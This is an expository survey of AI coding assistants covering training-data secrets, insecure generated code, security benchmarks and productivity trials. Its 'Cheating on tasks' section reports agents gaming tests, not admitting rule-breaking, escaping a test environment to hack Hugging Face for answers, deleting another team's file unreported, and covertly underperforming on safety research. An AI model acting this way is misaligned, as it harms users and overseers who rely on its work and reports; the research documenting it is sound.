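*IntelliCode Compose* (Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues, 2020) showed an example of TabNine suggesting what looked like somebody's private data. Programmers sometimes leave passwords, keys or personal details in public code by mistake, and a model trained on that code can learn to predict them.

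The researchers, who were building a completion tool for Microsoft, kept such data away from their model by replacing numbers, strings and comments with placeholders before training. They kept the most common values, such as "POST" and "default", because these are often useful. The 200 strings they kept made up only 18% of the strings in the Python data, so the tool could not suggest most of the strings that programs contain. OpenAI could hardly have done the same with Codex, which learned to follow requests by training on the comments and docstrings that this method removes.

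Chen and colleagues acknowledged that Codex could suggest secrets from its training data. They argued that anything sensitive in a public repository is already compromised. That is reasonable for a password, which the owner can change, but less so for personal details. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) cites a later study that found more than 2,000 credentials in code written by Copilot.

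The Codex paper also included a hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering for working out how a system could cause harm. The researchers expected over-reliance to become harder to prevent as models improved, because people check a tool less carefully when it is usually right. To test whether Codex chose secure settings, they asked models of several sizes to set up encryption, collected about 30,000 samples, and counted as insecure only the choices that cryptographers agree are bad. These were RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, which are too easy to break, and the AES cipher's ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns in the original.

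Codex made these choices in a significant share of the samples, and models ten times as large were not clearly better. A programmer who tried the code would have seen a message encrypted and then decrypted correctly, with no sign of a problem.

Another test involved malicious packages that attackers publish under names resembling those of popular packages. Codex seldom suggested one unprompted, but when the researchers typed the beginning of a misspelled name, it completed the misspelling instead of correcting it. A separate experiment measured this tendency to continue a programmer's mistakes in ordinary code.

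### Bugs in the context

Chen and colleagues wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 HumanEval problems. They chose bugs common in real code, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer for some inputs. For instance, one function should list the planets between two given planets. The faulty version works for Mercury and Uranus but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes the first planet is closer to the Sun.

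They then gave Codex models of different sizes 158 problems under several conditions:

1. The problem appeared alone.
2. Three other problems with correct solutions came before it.
3. Three other problems with buggy solutions came before it.
4. The buggy solutions came before it, along with a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

Codex wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. Adding a comment that asked for correct code helped a little but did not close the gap, which was wider for larger models. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of writing.

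The problems were the same each time, so the failures after buggy examples were not simply due to a lack of skill. Chen and colleagues call a model incompetent if it cannot do a task. They call it misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. Increasing model size usually reduces incompetence, but here it made the problem worse.

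The evidence that Codex could tell what the user wanted is weaker. The researchers did not test this directly, but assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to recognize the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had merely confused the model, because GitHub contains plenty of faulty code. Codex could have behaved this way without having intentions, because OpenAI had trained it to continue files the way real files continue, and a file that already contains several bugs probably contains more.

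This is a drawback of context-awareness. In the earlier example, the model reads `price_with_tax` in the file and uses it because new code tends to resemble the code around it. Training to predict the next token rewards copying a project's mistakes as much as copying its conventions. Larger models pick up more from the context, which probably explains why the gap grew. A model that ignored the surrounding code would not copy its bugs, but it would also have to guess the helper's name.

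The same applies to security holes. Suppose the shop's code contains this function:

```python
def find_orders(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

For a customer named Smith, it returns Smith's orders. But the database receives a single piece of text and cannot tell which part the programmer wrote. Someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name gets everybody's orders, because the condition is then true for every row. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the query. A safe version sends the name separately, so that the database treats it only as data:

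```python
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The two versions behave identically in a demonstration or in a test that uses ordinary names. If the programmer then asks for a function that finds refunds, the model is likely to copy whichever version is already in the file.

### The first security audit of Copilot

In August 2021, two months after Copilot's preview opened, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested how often Copilot wrote insecure code. The researchers started from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses published by MITRE, an American nonprofit. For each of 18 weaknesses, they prepared three short, unfinished programs, some adapted from documentation and some original. The programs did not contain the weakness, but an obvious way of finishing them could introduce it. One, for example, needed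 code to remove an email address from a database.

The researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 ways of finishing each program and discarded duplicates and any that would not compile. They checked the rest with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that scans code for known weaknesses, or by hand where CodeQL could not check them. They also tried 17 versions of one database task and 18 tasks in a language for designing computer chips. In total, they tested 89 scenarios and 1,689 programs, and about 40% of the programs were vulnerable. Copilot's first suggestion was vulnerable in 39% of the scenarios.

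The share of vulnerable programs varied with the type of weakness. It was 19% in tasks where an attacker might insert code into a web page and 60% in tasks where an attacker might reach files outside a permitted folder. A high confidence score from Copilot did not mean the code was secure. In one task, all 24 programs failed to check whether the computer had supplied the memory they requested, yet the top suggestion scored 0.96 out of 1. Copilot also often protected passwords with MD5, a method that programmers once considered secure and that still appears in old code.

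The researchers chose tasks where a security mistake was likely, so the 40% figure does not estimate how much of Copilot's code was insecure overall. If, for example, one function in ten carried that risk and Copilot got 40% of those wrong, 4% of its functions would be vulnerable. No programmers attempted the same tasks, so the study cannot show whether Copilot was worse than a person.

Other choices made the figure lower. Pearce and colleagues checked each program for only one weakness, although many had others, and they gave the benefit of the doubt to unfinished code. They left out seven of the 25 weaknesses, mostly because they could not judge them from a single file. One was a missing check on whether a user is allowed to do something.

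The database task gives the clearest evidence on how context affects the security of generated code. The researchers made several versions of the same file, each with one change, and counted how many of the programs generated from each version allowed SQL injection.

| Change to the file | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Safe database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| Unsafe database function added above | 17 of 18 |
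| Request begins "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Names and comments misspelled | 13 of 23 |
| Well-known programmer named as author | 4 of 25 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 17 out of 18 could not. One nearby function almost completely determined whether the new code was safe, and asking for secure code did not help. The password tasks showed a similar effect. When the file already imported bcrypt, a library for protecting passwords, 5 of 21 programs were vulnerable, compared with 35 of 40 in the two tasks without it.

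Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the Python part with a 2023 version of Copilot, using 29 scenarios and 12 weaknesses. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, though the paper's introduction gives 35.35% and 25.06%. Some of the fall may be because the two teams removed duplicates differently.

The changes were also uneven. None of the newer version's 47 programs for the three credential tasks had a password written into the code, a fault that appeared in all three tasks in 2021. Among programs that rebuild objects from untrusted data, however, the vulnerable share rose from 29% to 61%.

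*Asleep at the Keyboard?* could not show how secure Copilot's code was in ordinary projects. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined Copilot's code in real projects and checked it for every kind of weakness. More than 35% of the snippets contained at least one, according to Majdinasab and colleagues, and the weaknesses were of 42 kinds. The similarity to Pearce and colleagues' 40% is partly a coincidence, since the 2023 study looked for any weakness in ordinary code, while Pearce and colleagues looked for one particular weakness in risky code. Still, the later finding makes it harder to dismiss the earlier one as a product of the chosen scenarios.

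### Security of agent-written code

Agents run the code they write, which catches crashes and wrong answers but not necessarily security holes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly. Vibe coding means describing software in plain language and accepting the result without reading the code.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six recent models on a wider range of tasks. They collected 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and turned each into three tasks by removing the affected function, the whole file, or a larger part of the project. The agent had to write the missing code from a description of what it should do, which didn't mention security. Some hidden tests checked whether the program worked, and others attacked the running program to see whether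 the old vulnerability had returned.

The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%. It produced such code at all three sizes for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

In one task, the agent had to rebuild a service that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format often used for settings. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote a 207-line program and its own 33 checks. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It used the YAML library's default reader, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe reader instead. Pearce and colleagues had tested the same choice in Python five years earlier.

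Wu and colleagues also repeated the tasks with four of the models after adding one sentence that asked for secure code.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

With the reminder, three of the models improved by 15 to 21 points. In the Codex paper's terms, many of their original failures were therefore cases where the model could write secure code but did not. This is progress since 2021, when asking Copilot for secure code had no visible benefit. But more than half of each model's attempts still failed with the reminder, and those failures may reflect a lack of skill.

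The reminder helped least with weaknesses that depended on an unwritten policy. Without the reminder, the six models together wrote working and secure code for 34.3% of the tasks involving memory errors, where the defense is usually a check within the code being written. The rate was 2.4% for tasks where an attacker could make the server send requests to forbidden addresses, and 0.7% for tasks where the program could reveal data it should withhold. To prevent these two weaknesses, an agent has to work out who will use the program and what they should not see. Pearce and colleagues had left out the forbidden-address weakness because they considered it too hard to judge, so their 40% figure does not cover one of the weaknesses that agents now handle worst.

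Surrounding code still seems to be a source of flaws. Every model wrote secure code at least as often when rebuilding a large part of a project as when filling in a single function, although it was harder to produce working code for the larger task. Wu and colleagues suggest that the structure around a missing function leads models to repeat the original flaw. In an audit of failed attempts, they also found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced the project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability.

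Extra work by the agent did not reliably make code more secure, and secure solutions mostly took about as many steps as vulnerable ones. *DualGauge* (2025), which tested code written from a specification alone, concluded that the software around an agent does not dependably fix insecure code. The agents in that study often submitted code once it passed tests they had written themselves, and those tests could miss the same problems the agents had missed when writing the code.

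Agents do much better when the task is to repair a known vulnerability. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) tested three generations of Claude models on 112 such repairs. The share of repairs that stopped the known attack rose from 77.7% to 84.8% and then 90.2%. The share that passed the project developers' own tests also rose but stayed well below these figures, so blocking the known attack did not always mean the repair was sound.

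The benchmark from Wu and colleagues shows that working code is weak evidence of secure code, even from the best models. Like the 2021 audit, it covers deliberately chosen risky tasks, and it favors difficult ones, so its 25% figure does not mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. The figure also does not show that agents are worse than people, because every task comes from code in which the original programmers had left the vulnerability. The experiments in the next section address whether programmers notice such flaws in suggested code.

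### Cheating on tasks

Besides the faults that models fail to prevent, agents sometimes get a good score without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The 2021 program that recognized only the Woodall number in its tests was a small example, and an agent with access to files and commands can go much further.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, checked whether five OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated in tests of hacking skill. The models had to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems while following set rules, which all five sometimes broke. The cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

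When the institute also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but a user still cannot rely on an agent's own account of how it got a result.

Cheating can also affect people outside the test. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

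In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing comparable figures for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

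GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With only 25 scenarios, the order of models with similar scores means little, but a difference between 1% and 50% is real. Rates can vary greatly even within one company, as Google's two Gemini models show.

Even the lowest cheating rate would matter to someone who uses agents heavily. If everyday work had as many opportunities to cheat as these scenarios, and each run were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

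An agent can also mislead by doing less than it could. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Machine-checked proofs

A misleading answer does little harm when it is a mathematical proof that a program can check. Unlike a test, which runs a program on particular inputs, a proof can establish that something holds for every input. Programmers can write such proofs in a language that lets a small program, the proof checker, verify each step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a good checker brings *f*, the share of wrong answers accepted, close to zero.

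Formal proofs about how code behaves took experts years to write. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early report by the software company Galois, found that the agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps independently but still needed a person to guide it as a "project manager". *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

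These proofs are much stronger evidence than a passed test, but only for the properties they state. Freedom from memory errors is comparatively easy to state because it means much the same thing in every program. The agents tested by Wu and colleagues also did best on memory errors, and did worst on unwritten policies about who may see which data. Someone has to write such a policy down correctly before a model can prove that a program follows it.

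## Experiments with programmers

The security audits tested code that nobody had reviewed. In ordinary use, a programmer reads a suggestion and can reject or repair it, so the outcome depends on the person as well as the model. To measure the two together, researchers give an assistant to some programmers but not others and compare the results. If they assign the assistant at random, other differences between the groups should even out, provided the groups are large enough. The first experiments often had too few programmers to detect anything but a large effect.

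### Popular but not measurably faster

In January 2021, before Copilot existed, Frank Xu, Bogdan Vasilescu and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University published *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language*, a trial of a programming plug-in. The plug-in took a request in English, such as "reverse a list", and displayed seven pieces of code generated by a model, followed by seven from Stack Overflow. The model was an older design trained on Stack Overflow and Python documentation, and it did not take the programmer's file as input.

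The 31 participants, mostly software engineers and computer science students, each received eight Python tasks, such as drawing a chart from a data file, and had the plug-in for half of them. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that the plug-in added 16 seconds to a task. The standard error was 196 seconds, so the true effect could plausibly range from six minutes faster to nearly seven minutes slower. Correctness scores were 0.44 points higher with the plug-in, on a ten-point scale, but this difference could also be due to chance. Most participants still enjoyed using the plug-in.

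The missing context was probably one handicap. An experienced Python programmer on the team took 50 of the participants' requests and tried to write the intended code. The programmer could do so for 20 requests from the text alone, and for 34 when also given the participant's file. Participants had left out details already on the screen, such as the name of the variable they wanted to save.

*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) compared Copilot, which reads the file being edited, with IntelliSense, the ordinary completion list in Microsoft's editor. The 24 participants, nearly all students, did one Python task with each tool, with a limit of about 20 minutes. Those who finished averaged 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Five people failed to finish with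 Copilot and two with IntelliSense, which could also be due to chance.

The averages exclude participants who did not finish. If each unfinished attempt counts as 20 minutes, the average time is between 11 and 12 minutes with either tool. Yet 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, mainly because it gave them a starting point and saved them from searching the web.

The recordings suggest why the average barely changed. Copilot wrote almost the whole program for four participants, who had little or nothing to fix. In three of the five failures, it wrote faulty code that the participant then spent the session trying to debug. Half of the participants reported difficulty understanding or changing its code. One threw away an entire function because they could not tell how to fix the parts that were wrong.

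### A web server in less than half the time

The best-known result in favor of Copilot comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a request as text and returned the right response as text, without handling network traffic. Timing ended when the code first passed 12 tests, which participants could see. Faster programmers earned more, from $20 for taking over two and a half hours to $160 for taking under 30 minutes.

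In each group, 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The share who finished was seven percentage points higher with Copilot, but that difference could be due to chance.

This is good evidence of a large gain on this task, though the confidence interval includes much smaller gains than the headline figure. The task also suited the tool, because simple web servers are common in public code. Participants could see from the tests when they were done, so they had little need to judge the code themselves. Peng and colleagues did not examine the code's quality, and they warned that the result might not carry over to large projects.

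### Security and confidence

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, tested whether people catch the kinds of security flaws that audits had found in Copilot's suggestions. They gave 33 participants an assistant based on Codex, while 14 others worked without one. Everyone could search the web. Most participants were university students, and they did not need to know about security to take part. Two researchers graded the answers to five short tasks.

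| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The database task needed the same precaution as the customer search in the SQL injection example above. Twelve of the 33 people with the assistant wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 without the assistant.

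Perry and colleagues concluded that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code, a somewhat stronger claim than their figures support. When they combined all the tasks and adjusted for experience and training, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. None of the five tasks showed a significant effect in the adjusted analysis after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

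Other trials found smaller effects. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that Sandoval and colleagues found only 10% more security bugs among people who wrote C with an assistant. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that Zare and Assal found that Copilot generally made no difference to security for either novices or experienced developers. The experiments therefore leave open whether an assistant makes a programmer's code less secure, but they give little reason to expect that programmers will remove most of the flaws in its suggestions.

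The findings about confidence are more worrying. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who wrote insecure answers also trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones. On the folder task, their average trust ratings in the survey were 4.0 and 1.5, respectively.

One participant got signing code that lacked an import, worked out the missing line from the error message, wrote tests and submitted the code when it passed, but it was still insecure. Another was unsure about a rule for encryption keys and said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Ordinary testing would not have resolved that doubt, as with the insecure encryption that Codex wrote.

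### Trials inside companies

Laboratory tasks are short and artificial. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) instead analyzed three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers Copilot to use in their normal work. The experiments involved 1,746 developers at Microsoft, starting in September 2022, and 320 at Accenture and 3,054 at an unnamed electronics manufacturer, both in 2023. All three used the early Copilot, which completed code at the cursor. The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

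Many developers ignored the offer. Only 8.5% of those invited at Microsoft had signed up after two weeks, and reminders the following February raised this to 42.5%. In April, Microsoft ended the experiment early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too. A plain comparison of the groups would therefore understate the effect on people who used the tool. The usual correction is

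effect on users = (output of invited group − output of control group) / (share using it in invited group − share using it in control group).

If 40% of the invited group used Copilot, nobody in the control group did, and the invited group produced 10% more, the estimated gain for users would be 10% divided by 0.4, or 25%. This assumes that an invitation has no effect on people who ignore it. The division also makes the uncertainty two and a half times as large, which is why the results were imprecise even with thousands of developers. Cui and colleagues used a refined version of this method that gives more weight to weeks when use differed most between the groups.

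Across the three trials, Copilot raised completed pull requests by an estimated 26%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had abandoned another trial after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Including that trial, with assumptions about who had used Copilot, lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

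More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished work, since a developer can split one change into two, but Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17% while the number of builds almost doubled, perhaps because developers were accepting suggestions and compiling them to see if they worked.

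*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a similar figure from a timed trial inside a company, in which developers with AI were about 21% faster after adjustment for other factors.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR's trial in early 2025 tested people who had less to gain from AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the flip, they could not make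 AI look productive by cutting the work into smaller pieces.

The developers were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure is adjusted for this.

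Using AI increased the developers' time by about 19%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted larger reductions, with economists estimating 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6 both with and without AI, but they misjudged how much difference AI made. The study's design may help explain this. Each developer did a task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody could see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Some developers also found work with AI less tiring, and may have taken that as a sign that they were working faster.

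People sometimes underestimate the benefit. The freelancers in Peng's experiment estimated that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, but the measured gain was larger. Users may well be right that an assistant helps them, but their estimates of how much it helps cannot replace measurement.

Becker and colleagues looked for evidence of 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some for five:

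- The developers expected too much of AI.
- They knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was often unusable.
- The AI lacked knowledge that was not written down anywhere.

Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Unfamiliarity with Cursor probably did not cause the slowdown, because developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount. With so few developers, these comparisons are suggestive at best. The researchers stressed that the result might not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

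### Reluctance to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. Its February report on more than 800 tasks, METR (2026), gave estimates more favorable to AI than those from the first trial.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
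| Late 2025, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR also considers the estimates unreliable because developers avoided working without AI. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

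A study can miss a large effect of AI if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI would halve the total time, from 36 hours to 18. If the developer keeps the long task out of the study, the measured effect is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Timing had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that AI probably sped up these developers by early 2026, and by more than the raw results show, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reported that METR had been unable to repeat its study. That is true in the most important sense, because the people who expected the largest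 benefit were the most likely to be missing.

Developers who refused to work without AI gave up paid work on tasks they had chosen themselves, which is a stronger sign of attachment than a favorable survey answer. Their refusal doesn't prove that AI made them faster, because developers in the first trial also believed it was helping them. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or a return to fixed tasks that everyone has to do.

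### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is noise. Vaithilingam and colleagues found no significant gain in speed from Copilot in the same year that Peng and colleagues found a gain of 56%. But the p-value in Vaithilingam's smaller study implies a range from roughly two and a half minutes slower to four and a half minutes faster, on tasks that took about ten minutes. A 21% reduction in time, the low end of Peng's interval, is well within that range.

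The gap between METR's first trial and the studies that found savings of 20% or more is harder to attribute to noise, because the work was different. A freelancer starting a toy web server has to look things up and type a lot of standard code, and an assistant helps with both. A developer with five years on a project already knows where the change belongs and what the maintainers will object to, while the assistant had to work this out or proceed without it. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) similarly concludes that gains are concentrated on well-defined tasks and among people with less knowledge of the project.

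The effect of experience is hard to separate from that of familiarity with a project. At Microsoft, newer and more junior employees were more likely to adopt Copilot and appeared to gain more from it. Peng and colleagues found a similar tendency among freelancers, though it fell just short of statistical significance. But inexperience does not guarantee a gain. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI, and found no significant time saving on average. The participants were 52 mostly junior engineers, according to InfoQ (2026). A trial like METR's, but with newcomers to a large project, would help separate the two effects.

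The tools also changed. In 2022 Copilot proposed a few lines at a time. Most of the work with AI in METR's first trial used Cursor's chat or agent, which can produce much more code for a person to read. By late 2025 agents were better at testing and correcting their own work. The ten returning developers went from a measured slowdown to a likely speedup. Better agents are a plausible cause, although changes in which developers and tasks entered the trial could account for part of it. Agents improved quickly during 2026, so even the late-2025 tools are now old.

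The studies also measured different things. Results can improve on one measure and worsen on another, whether the measure is time to a passing test, pull requests per week or time until a maintainer accepts a change. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research, with a single study typically using five. They concluded that assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence gives no simple answer that holds across settings.

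### What checking costs

Viewers of the Build demonstration had objected in 2020 that checking generated code would cost as much as writing it. A simple calculation shows when that would cancel the benefit. Let *w* be the time needed to write a piece of code by hand, *c* the time spent asking for it, waiting and checking the result, and *a* the chance that the result is usable. If the programmer writes the code by hand whenever the result is unusable, the average time with the assistant is *c* + (1 − *a*)*w*. The assistant saves time only if

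*c* < *a* × *w*.

If a line takes ten seconds to type and one second to check, a tool can be wrong almost nine times in ten and still save time. With longer code, it must be right more often. The developers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. At that rate, the AI saves time only if asking, waiting and checking together take less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand, and the limit is lower if accepted code needs repairs. Most of the developers reported making major changes to clean it up.

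That trial is the best support for the objection, but its recordings don't support the objection taken literally. Becker and colleagues labeled developers' activity in 84 hours of usable video, in steps of about ten seconds. When AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that took 119 minutes, 9% is about 11 minutes, far less than it would take to write the code. Developers did spend less time coding and searching for information, but this saved less time than prompting, waiting, reviewing and extra idle time added.

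The 9% may be too low, because testing and debugging had a separate category. Programmers also sometimes accept a suggestion before thinking about it, so the delay before they accept it does not include the checking they put off. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a laboratory study of how people using Copilot spend their time, proposed a correction for this.

Peng's web server experiment counts against the objection, because the 71 minutes included whatever checking the participants did, although the ready-made tests made checking unusually easy. *Echoes of AI* (2025) is a harder test of the objection, with 151 participants, almost all of them professionals. In the first phase, some added a feature to a Java web application with AI and others without it, and AI reduced the median time by 30.7%. In the second phase, new participants developed the resulting code further without AI. If the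 AI users had saved time by leaving behind code that was hard to understand, the new participants should have had more trouble with it. The researchers found no systematic difference in how easily people could work with the two kinds of code.

In Perry's experiment, by contrast, some of the apparent time saving came from participants not checking the assistant's code. Of the secure answers, 87% had required significant edits to the assistant's output. Accepting insecure code unchanged is faster, so it would appear as a gain in a study that measured only time or passed tests.

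Checking also takes skill, which people may not develop if the assistant does the work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who had used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz after their tasks than those who had not, and did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. InfoQ reports that people who used AI to ask conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code for them scored below 40%. The participants chose how to use it, so the more capable ones may have asked more questions. In *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), most students using Copilot for a first programming assignment expected to write code faster with it, but they also feared coming to depend on code they did not understand.

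## Usage data from deployed assistants

An experiment lasts a few hours or months, and METR's second trial had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. Companies that run coding assistants record which suggestions programmers accept and which changes they submit, over years and across thousands of people, on work that no researcher chose. The records also track code after it first runs, through review, release and sometimes removal. The data's weakness is that nobody assigned the assistants at random. Keen and productive programmers may adopt a tool first, and people may use it most in their busiest weeks.

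### IntelliCode Compose

The best early usage data come from IntelliCode Compose, a code completion tool that Svyatkovskiy and colleagues built at Microsoft. It suggested the rest of a line in Python, C#, JavaScript or TypeScript. They had removed private strings from its training data. In 2020 they published its laboratory scores together with figures on its use inside the company.

The model was a variant of GPT-2 with 366 million parameters. The team trained it from scratch on 1.2 billion lines of code from more than 52,000 popular GitHub projects. The software used beam search to compose a line. At each step it extended the most probable partial lines by one token and kept the best results. This can find a good line that begins with a slightly less likely token.

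With beam search, the full model took 2.7 seconds to search for lines of 25 tokens while keeping 15 candidates, and a version shrunk to about a quarter of the size still took 0.6 seconds. The team's user study had found that any response that took longer than 100 milliseconds felt like a delay. They met that limit by storing suggestions on the programmer's own machine.

If the programmer types `total = `, the server might return two continuations, `price_with_tax(price)` and `price_with_tax(item)`. The editor stores them as a tree, with their shared beginning as the trunk and the two endings as branches. If the programmer then types `pri`, the editor moves along the tree and shows what remains, without waiting for the server. It sends a new request only when the programmer types something other than a letter or digit.

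The tree also determines how much the editor displays. The editor follows the highest-scoring branch until no next piece scores at least a set fraction of the previous piece's score. If `price` and `item` are about equally likely, it can stop at `price_with_tax(` and let the programmer choose.

#### Laboratory scores and acceptance

In laboratory tests, the researchers compared the model's suggestions with the code that programmers had written. Their main measure, edit similarity, is based on how many single characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. The model averaged 86.7% for Python, while a GPT-2 model of nearly the same size, trained only on web text, scored 34.6%. In a separate check, 93% of the Python suggestions were syntactically correct, and about half of the failures the researchers inspected were just unfinished statements.

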